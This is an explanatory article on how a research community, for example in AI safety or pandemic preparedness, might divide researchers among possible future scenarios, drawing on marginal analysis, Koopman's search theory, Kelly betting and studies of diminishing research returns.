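# Low-hanging fruit and diminishing marginal returns in dividing a research community among scenarios

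## The problem of dividing researchers among possible futures

People combine two assumptions, low-hanging fruit and diminishing marginal returns, to argue that a research community should prepare for several possible futures at once, including unlikely ones, instead of having everyone work on the most likely one. The first assumption is that every possible future offers a few easy and valuable things to do. The second is that each additional researcher on a problem adds less than the one before. If both hold, the first person to prepare for an unlikely future may do more good than the hundredth person to prepare for a likely one.

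Dividing researchers among possible futures is a problem in decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. It is also a problem in game theory, because many people choose separately and the value of each choice depends on the others. Its most detailed application is in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Researchers in that field disagree about when such systems will arrive.

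### A hundred researchers and three scenarios

Suppose a community has 100 researchers, and one of three futures will happen: A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3, or C with probability 0.1. Nobody can find out which before the work has to start. Each future calls for its own kind of work and, as a simplification for now, work for one is useless in the other two. For example, the next pandemic might come from any of three virus families, each requiring a separate vaccine programme. How many of the 100 researchers should work on each future?

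Each possible future is a **scenario**. The line of work that would help if it happened is that scenario's **strategy**. A scenario's **weight** is its probability multiplied by what is at stake in it, such as the number of lives at risk. In the example the stakes are equal, so the weights are proportional to the probabilities. If C threatened six times as many lives as A, their weights would be equal.

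The **returns curve** of a strategy shows how much it achieves, if its scenario happens, as a function of the number of researchers working on it. The weight already accounts for the scenario's probability, so lowering the curve because the scenario is unlikely would count that probability twice.

Suppose that for each of the three strategies, total achievement is ten times the square root of the number of researchers working on it, so doubling the achievement takes four times as many people. The **marginal value** of a strategy is what one more researcher would add, given the number already working on it. Its **average value** is total achievement divided by the number of researchers.

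| Researchers on the strategy | Total achievement | Marginal value of the last to join | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 50.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The average contribution in a crowded field overstates what a new researcher adds, because it includes discoveries her colleagues made before she arrived. With 100 people at work, the average is 1.0, but the newest arrival adds only 0.5. If she could add 0.8 in another scenario of equal weight, she should move there, even though comparing 0.8 with the average would suggest staying.

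A researcher's expected gain is the value they add in a scenario multiplied by that scenario's probability. The hundredth researcher on A adds 0.5 in a scenario with probability 0.6, for an expected gain of 0.3. The first researcher on C adds 10 in a scenario with probability 0.1, for an expected gain of 1.0. So if all 100 researchers start on A, the community does better by moving at least one of them to C, even though C is only one-sixth as likely.

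### What counts as low-hanging fruit

Here, **low-hanging fruit** means valuable actions that require few resources and that nobody has taken yet.

Actions that meet only two of these conditions are easy to find. In the pandemic example, a proposal to rename a committee is cheap and nobody has written it, but it would save no one. Freezing samples of a rare virus for later study may be cheap and valuable, but if a laboratory did it last year, repeating it would gain nothing. A vaccine factory that nobody has built could be very valuable, but it is not cheap. *‘High-hanging Fruits’ and Coordination*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, uses the term "high-hanging fruits" for options like the factory, where a large payoff comes only after a large cost. It argues that they may be common and that people are likely to neglect them.

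Value here means value if the scenario happens. An action can be excellent low-hanging fruit in a scenario with a one-in-a-million chance, but the community should still leave it alone because the scenario's weight is so small. The condition "not yet taken" differs because it depends on what other people have already done. A scenario can have plenty of low-hanging fruit in January and none in June, even if the scenario itself hasn't changed.

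The **low-hanging-fruit assumption** generalises from such actions to the claim that, in every scenario, the first few researchers can achieve a lot, so the returns curve starts steeply. It is easy to point to one neglected problem with low-effort actions available, but the assumption also covers scenarios that nobody has examined yet.

### A steep start and a flattening curve

Low-hanging fruit means that the returns curve starts steeply, and diminishing returns means that it flattens. Either can hold without the other, but writers often mention them together, which is natural because the square-root curve above has both properties, as does the usual mental picture of an orchard. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi pairs them as methodological assumptions of research in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to help others most. Broi suggests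 that the movement's critics should turn from its core principles to tools of this kind.

In one hypothetical scenario, the useful work is inspecting 10,000 old dams. Each inspector can cover 100 of them, each inspection has a fair chance of preventing a flood, and finding a fault in one dam reveals nothing about the others. The first inspector does a great deal of good, and each additional inspector does just as much until the hundredth covers the last dams. The curve of total benefit is therefore steep and straight up to that point.

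The reverse case is an asteroid whose orbit astronomers already know almost perfectly. Each additional observer reduces the remaining uncertainty by less than the one before, so returns diminish from the first person onwards, but even the first reduces it only slightly.

This difference determines how researchers should be divided. If scenario C has the asteroid's curve and its first researcher adds 0.2, multiplying by C's probability gives an expected gain of 0.02. The hundredth researcher on A still contributes 0.3, so nobody should go to C, whether or not returns diminish. If all three scenarios instead have the dam inspectors' straight line, with the same slope, the hundredth person on A is as productive as the first, and everyone should work on A because it is the most likely scenario.

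Moving people from A to C is therefore justified only if returns on A have diminished with so many people already working on it, and the first people to work on C would contribute enough to make up for C's low probability. Evidence of diminishing returns on A doesn't establish how much the first person could contribute on C.

### One researcher and a whole community

A single researcher can usually work on only one thing, because expertise takes years to build. A virologist who splits her week evenly among three virus families may learn too little about each to be useful. She should normally pursue the one strategy where she would add most, given what other researchers are doing, and does not need to hedge within her own career.

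The community's question is how many researchers each strategy should have, and several strategies can each have many. Confusing this with an individual's question of what to work on leads to mistakes. If all 100 researchers agree that scenario A is the most likely, and each sensibly decides to work on only one scenario, then B and C get nobody, though no one judged that they deserved nobody. Conversely, a researcher who hears that the community should spread out may conclude that she should split her own time among scenarios.

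Another difficulty is that a community is not an agent. Broi quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who was answering the complaint that effective altruism is too individualistic: "I can determine only what I will do". Funders and career advisers can influence the overall division, but it mostly results from separate decisions. The best division is still worth working out, since without it nobody can tell whether those decisions have produced a sensible one.

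### Why a research portfolio is not a financial one

People who advise researchers to spread out often use the language of investment. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that different teams should work from different assumptions, because nobody knows how advanced AI systems will be designed. For example, researchers who assume that future systems will resemble present ones tend to run experiments on today's systems, while those who do not tend to work on theory. Krakovna identified assumptions that few groups had explored, such as that a future system will consist of many separately trained parts. She defended the somewhat controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, arguing that no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. She closed by advising researchers to hedge their bets.

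The analogy with finance is a weak reason for this advice, though the advice may well be right. An investor spreads her money because she will accept a somewhat lower expected gain to reduce her chance of ruin. She also invests too little to affect prices, so her second thousand pounds in a company's shares earns the same percentage return as her first. If she cared only about expected gain, she would put everything into the share with the highest expected return.

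If a research community aims to lower the probability of a catastrophe, a reduction of one percentage point in the total is worth the same whichever scenario it comes from. The community therefore has no reason to accept a smaller expected reduction in exchange for a more certain one. It is also large relative to the problems, so the number of researchers it assigns to a strategy affects how much the next one can add.

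In the middle column of the running example below, each researcher adds exactly 1 if their scenario happens, while the right-hand column uses the square-root curve. In both columns, 100 researchers on the scenario that happens achieve 100.

| Researchers on A, B and C | Expected achievement, straight line | Expected achievement, square-root curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 60, 30, 10 | 46 | 66 |
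| equal thirds | 33 | 58 |

With straight lines, the community should put everyone on A and accept a 40% chance that all the work is useless. Equal thirds would give the steadiest result, an achievement of 33 in every scenario, but would reduce the expected total by nearly half. A risk-averse investor might prefer this. With the square-root curve, dividing people in proportion to the probabilities beats concentration by 6 points. The uncertainty is the same in both columns, so this difference comes from the bend in the curve. The bend does not justify every way of spreading people, however, since equal thirds still do worse than putting everyone on A.

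A community may dislike risk as well. That would be an additional reason to spread, and it needs its own defence.

Krakovna also gives a better reason for a portfolio, which is that it makes at least some researchers more likely to turn out to be right. This is true, but being right is worth little if the one person who prepared for C could achieve nothing alone. Covering every assumption is worthwhile only where small teams get a lot done, so this argument also relies on the low-hanging-fruit assumption, without stating it.

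### Where the question comes from

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked out the core of the problem in 1879 in *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*, a short paper for the United States Coast Survey. He asked how to divide a fixed amount of money, time and energy among several investigations. His answer, as Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) explains, was to give each problem resources until all have the same "economic urgency", or marginal utility in modern terms. Carl Menger and Stanley Jevons had introduced marginal analysis into economics less than ten years before. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks one could fairly call the note the earliest work in economics that was scientific in the modern sense. It went almost unread until the 1970s, when the philosopher Nicholas Rescher brought it back to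 philosophers' attention.

Peirce used chemistry to illustrate diminishing returns. William Wollaston had made major discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea-tray, and by Peirce's day a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could not match them. Peirce added that early progress is cheap only after the investigator has paid the initial expenses.

In a later passage, *§23. Economy of Research*, he proposed starting with the most rewarding study, continuing it until starting another would be equally rewarding, and then advancing both together until a third is worth starting. He also allowed that some subjects may not repay any investigation. He limited the theory to people who seek the truth, remarking that the economics are entirely different for those who seek personal distinction, and that they seem to understand them well enough.

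In Peirce's worked example, an experimenter divides time between swinging a pendulum with its heavy end up and with its heavy end down, and both sets of measurements contribute to the result. In the modern problem, the scenarios exclude one another, so a future event can make some of the work pointless. Peirce's reasoning still applies if each strategy's returns are multiplied by its scenario's weight before they are compared.

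Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, proposed building a model of this kind for AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes the plan and lists a recommended grant of $119,670. The model was to estimate the marginal cost-effectiveness of extra resources, accounting for uncertainty over scenarios and diminishing marginal returns to work. The scenarios differed in when human-level AI arrives, what architecture it has, and whether better systems soon replace the first one.

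*Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute article based on an interview with Cotton-Barratt, illustrates how the most useful work depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it were five years away, researchers might do only the most essential work, such as making AI systems more transparent, while thirty years would leave time for more theory. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) leaned towards separate efforts for early and late arrival rather than a single strategy meant to serve both.

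The proposal assumed diminishing returns but not low-hanging fruit. It set out to estimate several quantities, including "near-sightedness", the tendency of researchers to find better answers to questions that are close at hand, which it planned to measure from past predictions about how to meet coming challenges. If the tendency is strong, the first few people who prepare for a distant scenario will achieve less than the first few who prepare for a near one, and the curve for the distant scenario will start less steeply.

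## The rule for the best division, and what low-hanging fruit contributes to it

It can be worth assigning researchers to a strategy even if its returns curve starts less steeply than the others. The minimum initial steepness can be calculated exactly from the scenario's weight and how much the researchers in other scenarios are still adding.

### Equal marginal values

Write wₛ for the weight of scenario s, xₛ for the number of researchers on its strategy, and fₛ(xₛ) for its returns curve. A community of N researchers wants to

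maximise the sum of wₛ fₛ(xₛ) over all scenarios, where the xₛ add up to N and none is negative.

The slope of the curve, fₛ′(xₛ), is the strategy's marginal value when xₛ people work on it. Suppose for now that xₛ can be any number, including a fraction.

Take a division that has people on both A and B, and move a sliver of one person's time, δ, from B to A. The total changes by δ times the difference between w_A f_A′(x_A) and w_B f_B′(x_B). If that difference is positive, the move is an improvement. If it is negative, the opposite move is. The division can therefore be the best one only if the difference is zero, and the same goes for every other pair of scenarios that have people. Navascués and Budroni (2018), in *Theoretical research without projects*, use this argument to divide a research budget among scientists. In symbols, some number λ exists such that

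wₛ fₛ′(xₛ) = λ for every scenario with at least some people.

This is Peirce's rule of equal urgency with the weights included. λ is also the community's gain from one extra researcher, whichever of these scenarios she joins.

An empty scenario is different, because people can move into it but not out of it. Leaving it empty is right if the marginal value of the first work there, wₛ fₛ′(0), is at most λ. A division that meets both conditions is the best one if returns diminish everywhere, but it may not be otherwise, which matters for curves that start flat.

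In practice the easiest way to find λ is by trial. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes the method for a search at sea. The searcher picks a value of λ, adds effort at every location until the return there has fallen to λ, and then totals the effort. If the total is less than the effort available, λ was too high.

The procedure is even simpler when researchers are counted as whole people, because they can be placed one at a time, each where she adds most. In the running example, with returns of ten times the square root of the number of researchers, the first researcher goes to A (an expected gain of 6.0), the second to B (3.0) and the third to A again (2.5). The first researcher on C would add 1.0, which is less than each of the first eleven placements adds, so C gets the twelfth researcher. After a hundred placements, the division is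 78 on A, 20 on B and 2 on C. Richardson (1986) notes in *Search Theory* that under diminishing returns, making the best choice at each step also gives the best total.

### The entry condition

A scenario should get someone only if

wₛ fₛ′(0) > λ.

The assumption that every scenario has low-hanging fruit means that this inequality holds for every scenario. Saying that a curve "starts steeply" is vague without a threshold for its initial slope, and the right threshold is λ/wₛ.

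Whether a scenario should get any researchers depends partly on the other scenarios. If fifty more people join the community, each additional researcher adds less to the crowded strategies and λ falls, so it may become worth assigning a first researcher to C even though nobody has discovered anything new about it. If A turns out to have plenty of useful work left for its eightieth researcher, λ stays high and it may be best to assign nobody to C.

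The test is also harder to pass for less likely scenarios, because halving a scenario's weight doubles the slope required. In the square-root example λ is about 0.34, so with a weight of 0.001 the first researcher would have to achieve about 340 if the scenario happened, whereas a hundred people on A achieve 100. The claim that every scenario has low-hanging fruit is therefore very strong when applied to thousand-to-one scenarios.

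### The same scenarios under seven returns curves

The table gives the best division of 100 researchers among A, B and C, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, when all three strategies have the same returns curve. In these formulas, ln is the natural logarithm and exp is the exponential function. Figures are rounded to whole people.

| Returns curve | Slope at zero | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(x) | infinite | 60 | 30 | 10 |
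| square root of x | infinite | 78 | 20 | 2 |
| ln(1 + x/10) | 0.1 | 68 | 29 | 3 |
| ln(1 + x/20) | 0.05 | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| 1 − exp(−x/20) | 0.05 | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| 1 − exp(−x/50) | 0.02 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| x (straight line) | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The slope of ln(x) is 1/x, so the best division makes w/x equal in all three scenarios. The number of people in each scenario, x, is then proportional to its probability, w. The popular advice to divide effort in proportion to one's credences is right only for this curve among those in the table.

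The slope of the square root falls more slowly than that of ln(x). Doubling the number of people on A cuts the marginal value there by 29%, compared with half under ln(x). Crowding therefore wastes less, and the best division puts more people on A. The number of people on each scenario should be proportional to the square of its weight, so C, which is one-sixth as likely as A, gets one thirty-sixth as many people. The expected achievement is 67.8 on the scale used earlier, against 66 for a proportional division. In the extreme case of a straight line, crowding wastes nothing and everyone should work on A.

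Curves of the form ln(1 + x/c) behave as if every scenario already had c researchers' worth of useful work. With c = 10, the three scenarios start with the equivalent of 30 researchers, in addition to the 100 real ones. Dividing all 130 in proportion to the weights gives 78, 39 and 13, and subtracting the 10 already in each scenario leaves 68, 29 and 3. With c = 20, the total is 160 and C's proportional share is 16, but C already has the equivalent of 20. That existing work can't be moved to another scenario, so C gets no real researchers, and A and B share the 100. C would get its first researcher once the community grew beyond 140 real researchers.

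The curves ln(1 + x/20) and 1 − exp(−x/20) both start with a slope of 0.05, so the first person on C is worth the same under either. But C gets nobody under the logarithm and 14 people under the exponential, because the exponential flattens much faster and late arrivals on A and B add little. As a result, λ is about 0.0025 under the exponential, compared with 0.0064 under the logarithm. Low-hanging fruit sets the left-hand side of the entry condition, and diminishing returns on A and B lower the right-hand side.

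### Infinite slope at zero

Under ln(x), the marginal return is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. So wₛ fₛ′(0) is infinite and exceeds any λ, even if the scenario's weight is one in a million. Economists call an infinite marginal return at zero an Inada condition, after Ken-Ichi Inada, who introduced such conditions in 1963. They impose it on models of economic growth to rule out corner solutions, such as an economy that accumulates no capital.

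Ruling out corner solutions is convenient in a growth model, but here the community wants to know whether to accept one. Giving every scenario the curve ln(x) assumes from the start that every scenario should get some researchers, so it can't be used to show that they should. The square root has a milder form of the same defect.

The logarithm is also odd because it equals minus infinity at x = 0, so leaving any scenario empty, however improbable, counts as an infinite loss. It is poorly suited to thinking about low-hanging fruit, because the best division doesn't depend on how much a researcher can do in each scenario. If researchers on C turn out to be twice as productive, its curve becomes ln(2x), which equals ln(x) plus a constant. The slope is unchanged, so C still gets exactly ten people.

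An infinite slope also doesn't guarantee that a scenario gets a full-time researcher. Suppose we add a fourth scenario, D, with probability 0.01, and lower the other probabilities slightly to make room. D gets one researcher under ln(x), but under the square root it gets about 0.02 of a researcher, or roughly one week of one person's year. If researchers can't be split, D gets nobody under the square root, because the first full-time researcher on D would have an expected gain of 0.1, less than the 0.34 she would add elsewhere.

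Navascués and Budroni point out that one can redraw a productivity curve to have an infinite slope at zero while changing it only for budgets below a thousandth of a euro. They conclude that assuming an infinite slope does no harm in practice, which is fair for their purpose, since no agency awards grants that small. But because the change affects only such tiny budgets, no observation could establish that the slope is infinite. It is more useful to ask what the first full-time person, or the first team big enough to function, would achieve.

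### Koopman's theory of search

The exponential curves were already used outside research policy during the Second World War, when the United States Navy had limited hours of flying and sailing in which to look for enemy submarines. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out how to divide those hours among regions of sea, given the probability that the target was in each. The regions correspond to scenarios and the hours to researchers. A submarine is in only one region, just as only one scenario happens, and searching the wrong region finds nothing.

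*The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953) presented the problem in general terms, as dividing limited effort between two related tasks. Koopman (1957) set out the theory of search, with much the same content as a chapter of a confidential report.

The curve is exponential because a random searcher sometimes looks in the same place twice. Morse, who had headed the wartime group, derives it in *Search Theory* (1974) for a person scanning an area at random. If each glance has a small chance g of catching the target, the chance of missing it in all n glances is (1 − g)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−gn). Morse applies the formula to finding a book on unsorted shelves, which people scan at 100 to 200 books a minute. At 100 a minute, someone facing 1,000 books has about a 63% chance of finding the right one in ten minutes. A perfectly systematic reader would be certain to find it in that time,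 and her returns would follow a straight line until then, like those of the dam inspectors.

On this reading, 1 − exp(−x/20) describes researchers who each remove about 5% of the remaining chance of failure. Koopman's rule then determines the order in which scenarios start to receive researchers. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives the two-region case step by step and finds a threshold for each region, below which that region gets no effort. In the running example, everyone works on A until it has 14 people, when the chance that A happens and the work fails has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3, the same as B's. New recruits then divide equally between A and B until this chance is 0.1 for each, with 36 people on A and 22 on B. C starts to receive researchers only after these 58 people have been placed. The last 42 recruits divide equally among all three scenarios,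 which gives 50, 36 and 14.

Later recruits should divide equally even though A is six times as likely as C, because earlier recruits have already used up A's advantage. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) proves the corresponding result for a continuous area, where extra effort is spread evenly over the part already searched. The proof works for the exponential curve and does not carry over to other shapes. Under ln(x), later recruits would keep dividing 6 to 3 to 1.

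Richardson works through the case of an object whose position follows a bell curve around a best guess. The best plan is to search only within a disk, which widens as more time becomes available. At any given moment, the searchers rightly ignore everything outside the disk, even though every point of the ocean has some probability of containing the object. The theory helped in the search for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and for the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968.

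Search theory also shows how an unlikely place can come first. The search should start where the probability divided by the size of the area is highest, because a small area takes little effort to cover. In the earlier example with the curve 1 − exp(−x/50), C got nobody. Suppose now that C alone is a small problem, with the curve 1 − exp(−x/5). Its slope at zero is ten times as steep, so the first three researchers in the whole community should go to C, ahead of A. The best division of 100 becomes 63, 28 and 9, even though C is no more probable than before. This is the strongest form of the low-hanging-fruit argument, and it rests on a claim that someone could check, namely that C is a small problem.

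Even then, a researcher's expected gain can't exceed the scenario's weight, even if they solve its whole problem alone, because these curves never exceed 1, which stands for complete success. If the curve is 1 − exp(−x/20) everywhere and λ is 0.0025, a scenario with a probability below about 1 in 400 doesn't warrant a full-time researcher, no matter how easy its work is.

Engler reports Koopman's finding that a search can be planned in stages without losing anything. If a first search fails and the searchers then divide additional effort in the best way, the total effort in each area is the same as if they had planned for the larger amount from the outset. For a research community, this means that growth never requires anyone to leave a strategy, as long as returns diminish and the weights stay the same. This is reassuring because expertise takes a long time to build.

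Some of the theory transfers less well. An unsuccessful search of one region makes it more likely that the target is in another, whereas a year of unsuccessful work on C doesn't change how likely C is to happen. INFORMS (2017), the professional society for operations research, lists among the major assumptions of later results that searchers can divide their effort as finely as they like. An aircraft can spend six minutes over a region, but it is hard to make use of a tenth of a virologist's time. The exponential shape also suits military search better than prospecting for oil or minerals, which is why de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, found a rule that covers other shapes. A research community has to consider which shape applies to it before it can use any of the numbers.

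### What a wrong division costs

Under ln(x) the cost of a mistake has an exact formula. Let qₛ be the share of researchers that scenario s actually gets. The best share is wₛ, so the expected loss is the sum of wₛ [ln(wₛN) − ln(qₛN)]. N cancels, leaving

loss = the sum of wₛ ln(wₛ/qₛ).

Mathematicians call this quantity the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between weights and shares. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise.

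An equal split into thirds has a loss of 0.20. A well-divided community of M researchers achieves ln(M) plus a constant, so this loss is the same as shrinking from 100 researchers to 100 × exp(−0.20), or about 82. The equal split therefore wastes the equivalent of about 18 researchers. A division of 90, 9 and 1 has a loss of 0.35 and wastes the equivalent of about 29.

The next table repeats the calculation for two other curves. Each entry is the number of researchers, out of 100, that a well-divided community could lose before doing as badly.

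| Division (A, B, C) | ln(x) | Square root | ln(1 + x/20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal thirds | 18 | 28 | 28 |
| 60, 30, 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 78, 20, 2 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 90, 9, 1 | 29 | 3 | 6 |
| 100, 0, 0 | infinite loss | 22 | 15 |

Neglecting the unlikely scenarios appears to waste many researchers in the first column and fairly few in the others. The division 90, 9, 1 wastes 29 researchers if returns are logarithmic all the way down to zero, but only 3 under the square root. Most of the loss in the first column comes from the part of the curve near zero, which nobody has good evidence about.

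A division in proportion to the weights wastes at most about 5 researchers under any of the six bending curves in the earlier table, but 23 under the straight line. A community that is confident that returns diminish, but does not know how fast, could reasonably adopt it as a rule of thumb. However, the calculation assumes that all scenarios have the same curve. If C's first ten researchers would achieve nothing, the rule wastes them.

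Real curves are likely to differ, and Navascués and Budroni give a small example of how much output can be lost by ignoring the differences. They took six Austrian grant holders in theoretical physics and mathematics, and fitted a curve to each person's paper counts before and after the grant. On these curves, an equal division of the money yields about 184 papers, and the best division yields 225. They also tried a simpler rule, which moves money until everyone has the same *average* output per euro. This is the wrong quantity to equalise, but it yields 213. They prove that, when returns diminish and no one has a guaranteed minimum, this simpler rule always achieves at least half of the best possible total. The example rests on two data points per person, and they themselves call paper counts a terrible measure, so it does little more than illustrate the method. Still, it suggests that a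 community can get most of the benefit from a rough version of the optimal rule.

All of this takes the weights as given. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) notes that the best search plan maximises the chance of success according to the searcher's own probabilities, which may be mistaken. Under ln(x), the same formula gives the loss from mistaken weights. If a community assigns three scenarios weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 when the evidence supports 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and divides its people accordingly, it wastes the equivalent of about 10 researchers.

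### Kelly betting

The logarithmic case is mathematically the same as a gambling problem that Kelly (1956) posed in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*: how should a gambler with inside information divide his capital among the possible outcomes if he bets repeatedly and reinvests his winnings? In a horse race, a gambler who puts a fraction b of his money on the winner, at odds that return o pounds for each pound, multiplies his capital by o × b. Over many races these factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the long-run growth rate of his capital is the average of ln(o × b).

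Maximising that average is the ln(x) problem with bets in place of researchers. When the track takes no cut, the best bets are proportional to the probabilities of winning, whatever the odds. The odds don't affect the best bets for the same reason that doubling productivity on C didn't affect the best division. *Phase transitions in optimal strategies for betting* (2020) identifies the growth lost by betting differently as the relative entropy between the probabilities and the bets.

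*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) breaks the growth rate down further. A gambler who knew every winner in advance would have the highest growth rate. Not knowing lowers his growth rate by the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the race is, and betting badly lowers it further by the relative entropy. In the running example under ln(x), uncertainty alone reduces 100 researchers to the equivalent of 41 who know which scenario will happen. An equal split reduces the 41 to 33, the number of people it puts on each scenario. Finding out which scenario will happen would therefore help this community far more than perfecting the division.

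If the track takes a cut, Kelly's gambler holds some money back and doesn't bet on certain horses. The money he holds back guarantees him something whichever horse wins, so it has the same role as the phantom researchers in ln(1 + x/c) and again leads to an entry condition. He bets on a horse only if its probability multiplied by its odds exceeds a threshold.

Kelly's result depends on the gambler reinvesting his winnings many times, so it doesn't justify spreading researchers in proportion to probabilities. The logarithm appears because the law of large numbers applies to repeated reinvestment, and Kelly was explicit that it has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. He imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest the winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return every time, which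 is the straight-line answer of 100, 0, 0. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) examines the cases in between, where the number of races is finite. The gambler then has to trade off growth against the probability of success, and Kelly's answer emerges only as the number of races grows without limit.

A research community preparing for A, B or C bets only once. It cannot reinvest what it wins in one future to prepare for the next, so the structure of the bet gives no reason to use a logarithm. Any reason to use one has to come from the research itself, for instance because each discovery takes more work than the last.

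## Why research returns diminish, and what has been measured

Research returns can diminish for several reasons, and a community with a scenario no one is working on needs to know which ones apply. Better coordination removes only some kinds of crowding. We can also infer how much the first researcher can achieve from only some of the reasons.

### Doing the best tasks first

Suppose the strategy for scenario C consists of three tasks. Freezing virus samples takes one researcher-year (one person's work for a year) and is worth 6. Testing existing drugs takes 5 researcher-years and is worth 10, and designing a vaccine takes 12 and is worth 12. A team that starts with the highest value per researcher-year achieves 6 in the first researcher-year, 2 in each of the next five, and 1 in each of the last twelve. If it took the tasks in reverse order, it would achieve the same total of 28 in the same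 18 researcher-years, but its returns would rise from 1 to 6 per researcher-year.

The curve therefore bends because of the order in which people do the tasks. They need to know roughly what each task is worth and how long it will take, and be free to choose the order. If frozen samples are useless until someone has built a secure laboratory, the team must start with the laboratory, even if it achieves little by itself.

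People who talk about low-hanging fruit usually mean this mechanism, because the curve's initial slope is the value per year of the best task. But even the best task may achieve very little, as with the asteroid observers.

### Several attempts at one problem

Now suppose that the whole strategy is one hard problem, and that each researcher has an independent 2% chance of solving it. As with Morse's random glances at a bookshelf, returns follow an almost exactly exponential curve. The chance that at least one of n researchers succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18% with 10 researchers, 64% with 50 and 87% with 100. The first researcher adds 2 percentage points and the fifty-first adds only 0.7, although she is just as likely to solve the problem. Her success adds nothing if any of the other fifty also succeeds, and there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

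These figures change a lot if the attempts share a weakness. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone's method is hopeless, and that otherwise each attempt has a 4% chance of success. A single attempt still succeeds 2% of the time, but the chance of at least one success is now only 17% with 10 attempts, 44% with 50 and 49% with 100, and it can't exceed 50% however many people try. The fifty-first researcher adds 0.26 percentage points instead of 0.73. She might do better to try a different method on the same problem before anyone considers moving her to another scenario.

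### Duplicated work and the cost of keeping up

Making many attempts is sensible when each will probably fail. In duplication, by contrast, two researchers complete the same task, and the second result adds nothing.

Suppose a strategy has 20 equally valuable one-year tasks, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. On average, 10 researchers complete 8 different tasks, 20 complete about 13, and 40 complete about 17. With a shared list of who is doing which task, the first 20 researchers would complete all 20 tasks, each adding the same value. A shared list would not help the researchers with 2% chances, who already know that they are all working on the same problem.

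Economists call duplication among researchers "stepping on toes". In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe the usual model, in which the output of new ideas is proportional to S^λ, where S is the number of researchers and λ is less than 1. With λ = 3/4, which they use as a robustness check, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 68%. They note that economists have not agreed on a value for λ, and that one has considered values above 1, since researchers can help each other through networks. They also expect more duplication when a field doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. So a strategy that could absorb 20 people joining over a decade may waste the work of several if they all join at once.

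A larger community also produces more for its members to read. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models researchers who either advance knowledge or catch up with what others have found. As the community grows, knowledge advances faster and each member has to spend more time catching up, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress. This result is derived mathematically from a model, not measured, but the mechanism is plausible, and it favours the first people to work on a scenario, who have little to read.

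### Who joins first

Returns also diminish if the most suitable people join first. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of researchers in the United States fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the labour force working in research roughly tripled.

Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. In survey data that follow the same graduates over time, people who leave research for other work earn less than researchers who stay. If those who leave were the closest to choosing another career, the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. Most of the estimated decline comes from the expansion of college education, which brought in students who would not previously have gone to college. Selection among graduates slightly offset the decline, because the share of graduates who go into research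 has fallen. Ekerdt and Wu also cite Danish data in which the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after a 2002 policy expanded enrolment.

Earnings are an imperfect measure of research ability, and Ekerdt and Wu were still updating the paper's appendix in July 2026. But the direction of the effect is believable for a research sector that grows by recruiting from outside.

Dividing an existing community among scenarios doesn't bring less able people into research. A virologist who moves from scenario A to scenario C may even be better suited to C. If the people best suited to C move first, returns on C diminish as others follow. But if the people least needed on A move first, they may be the least suited to C, and later arrivals may add more.

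### A problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt described another source of diminishing returns in a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. It depends only on people not knowing how hard a problem is, so it can arise without crowding or any ordering of tasks. It applies to problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, a problem in mathematics. It doesn't apply to giving every child a laptop, which is also hard, because anyone can estimate the cost.

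In the model, a problem of difficulty D takes D researcher-years to solve, and spending less achieves nothing. The true returns curve is therefore a single step, but since nobody knows where the step is, the *expected* curve is smooth. Its height at z researcher-years is the probability that D is at most z.

Cotton-Barratt's simplest assumption is that D is equally likely to fall in any interval of the same length on a logarithmic scale, between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. It is then as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 1,000 and 2,000. The chance of success by z is the share of the logarithmic scale that the work has covered:

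chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

With limits of 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, ln(y/x) is 6.91. Each doubling of effort between those limits adds ln(2) = 0.69 to the numerator, and so adds 0.69/6.91, or about 10 percentage points. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 researcher-years therefore adds no more than going from 10 to 20, although it takes 5,000 researcher-years of work instead of 10.

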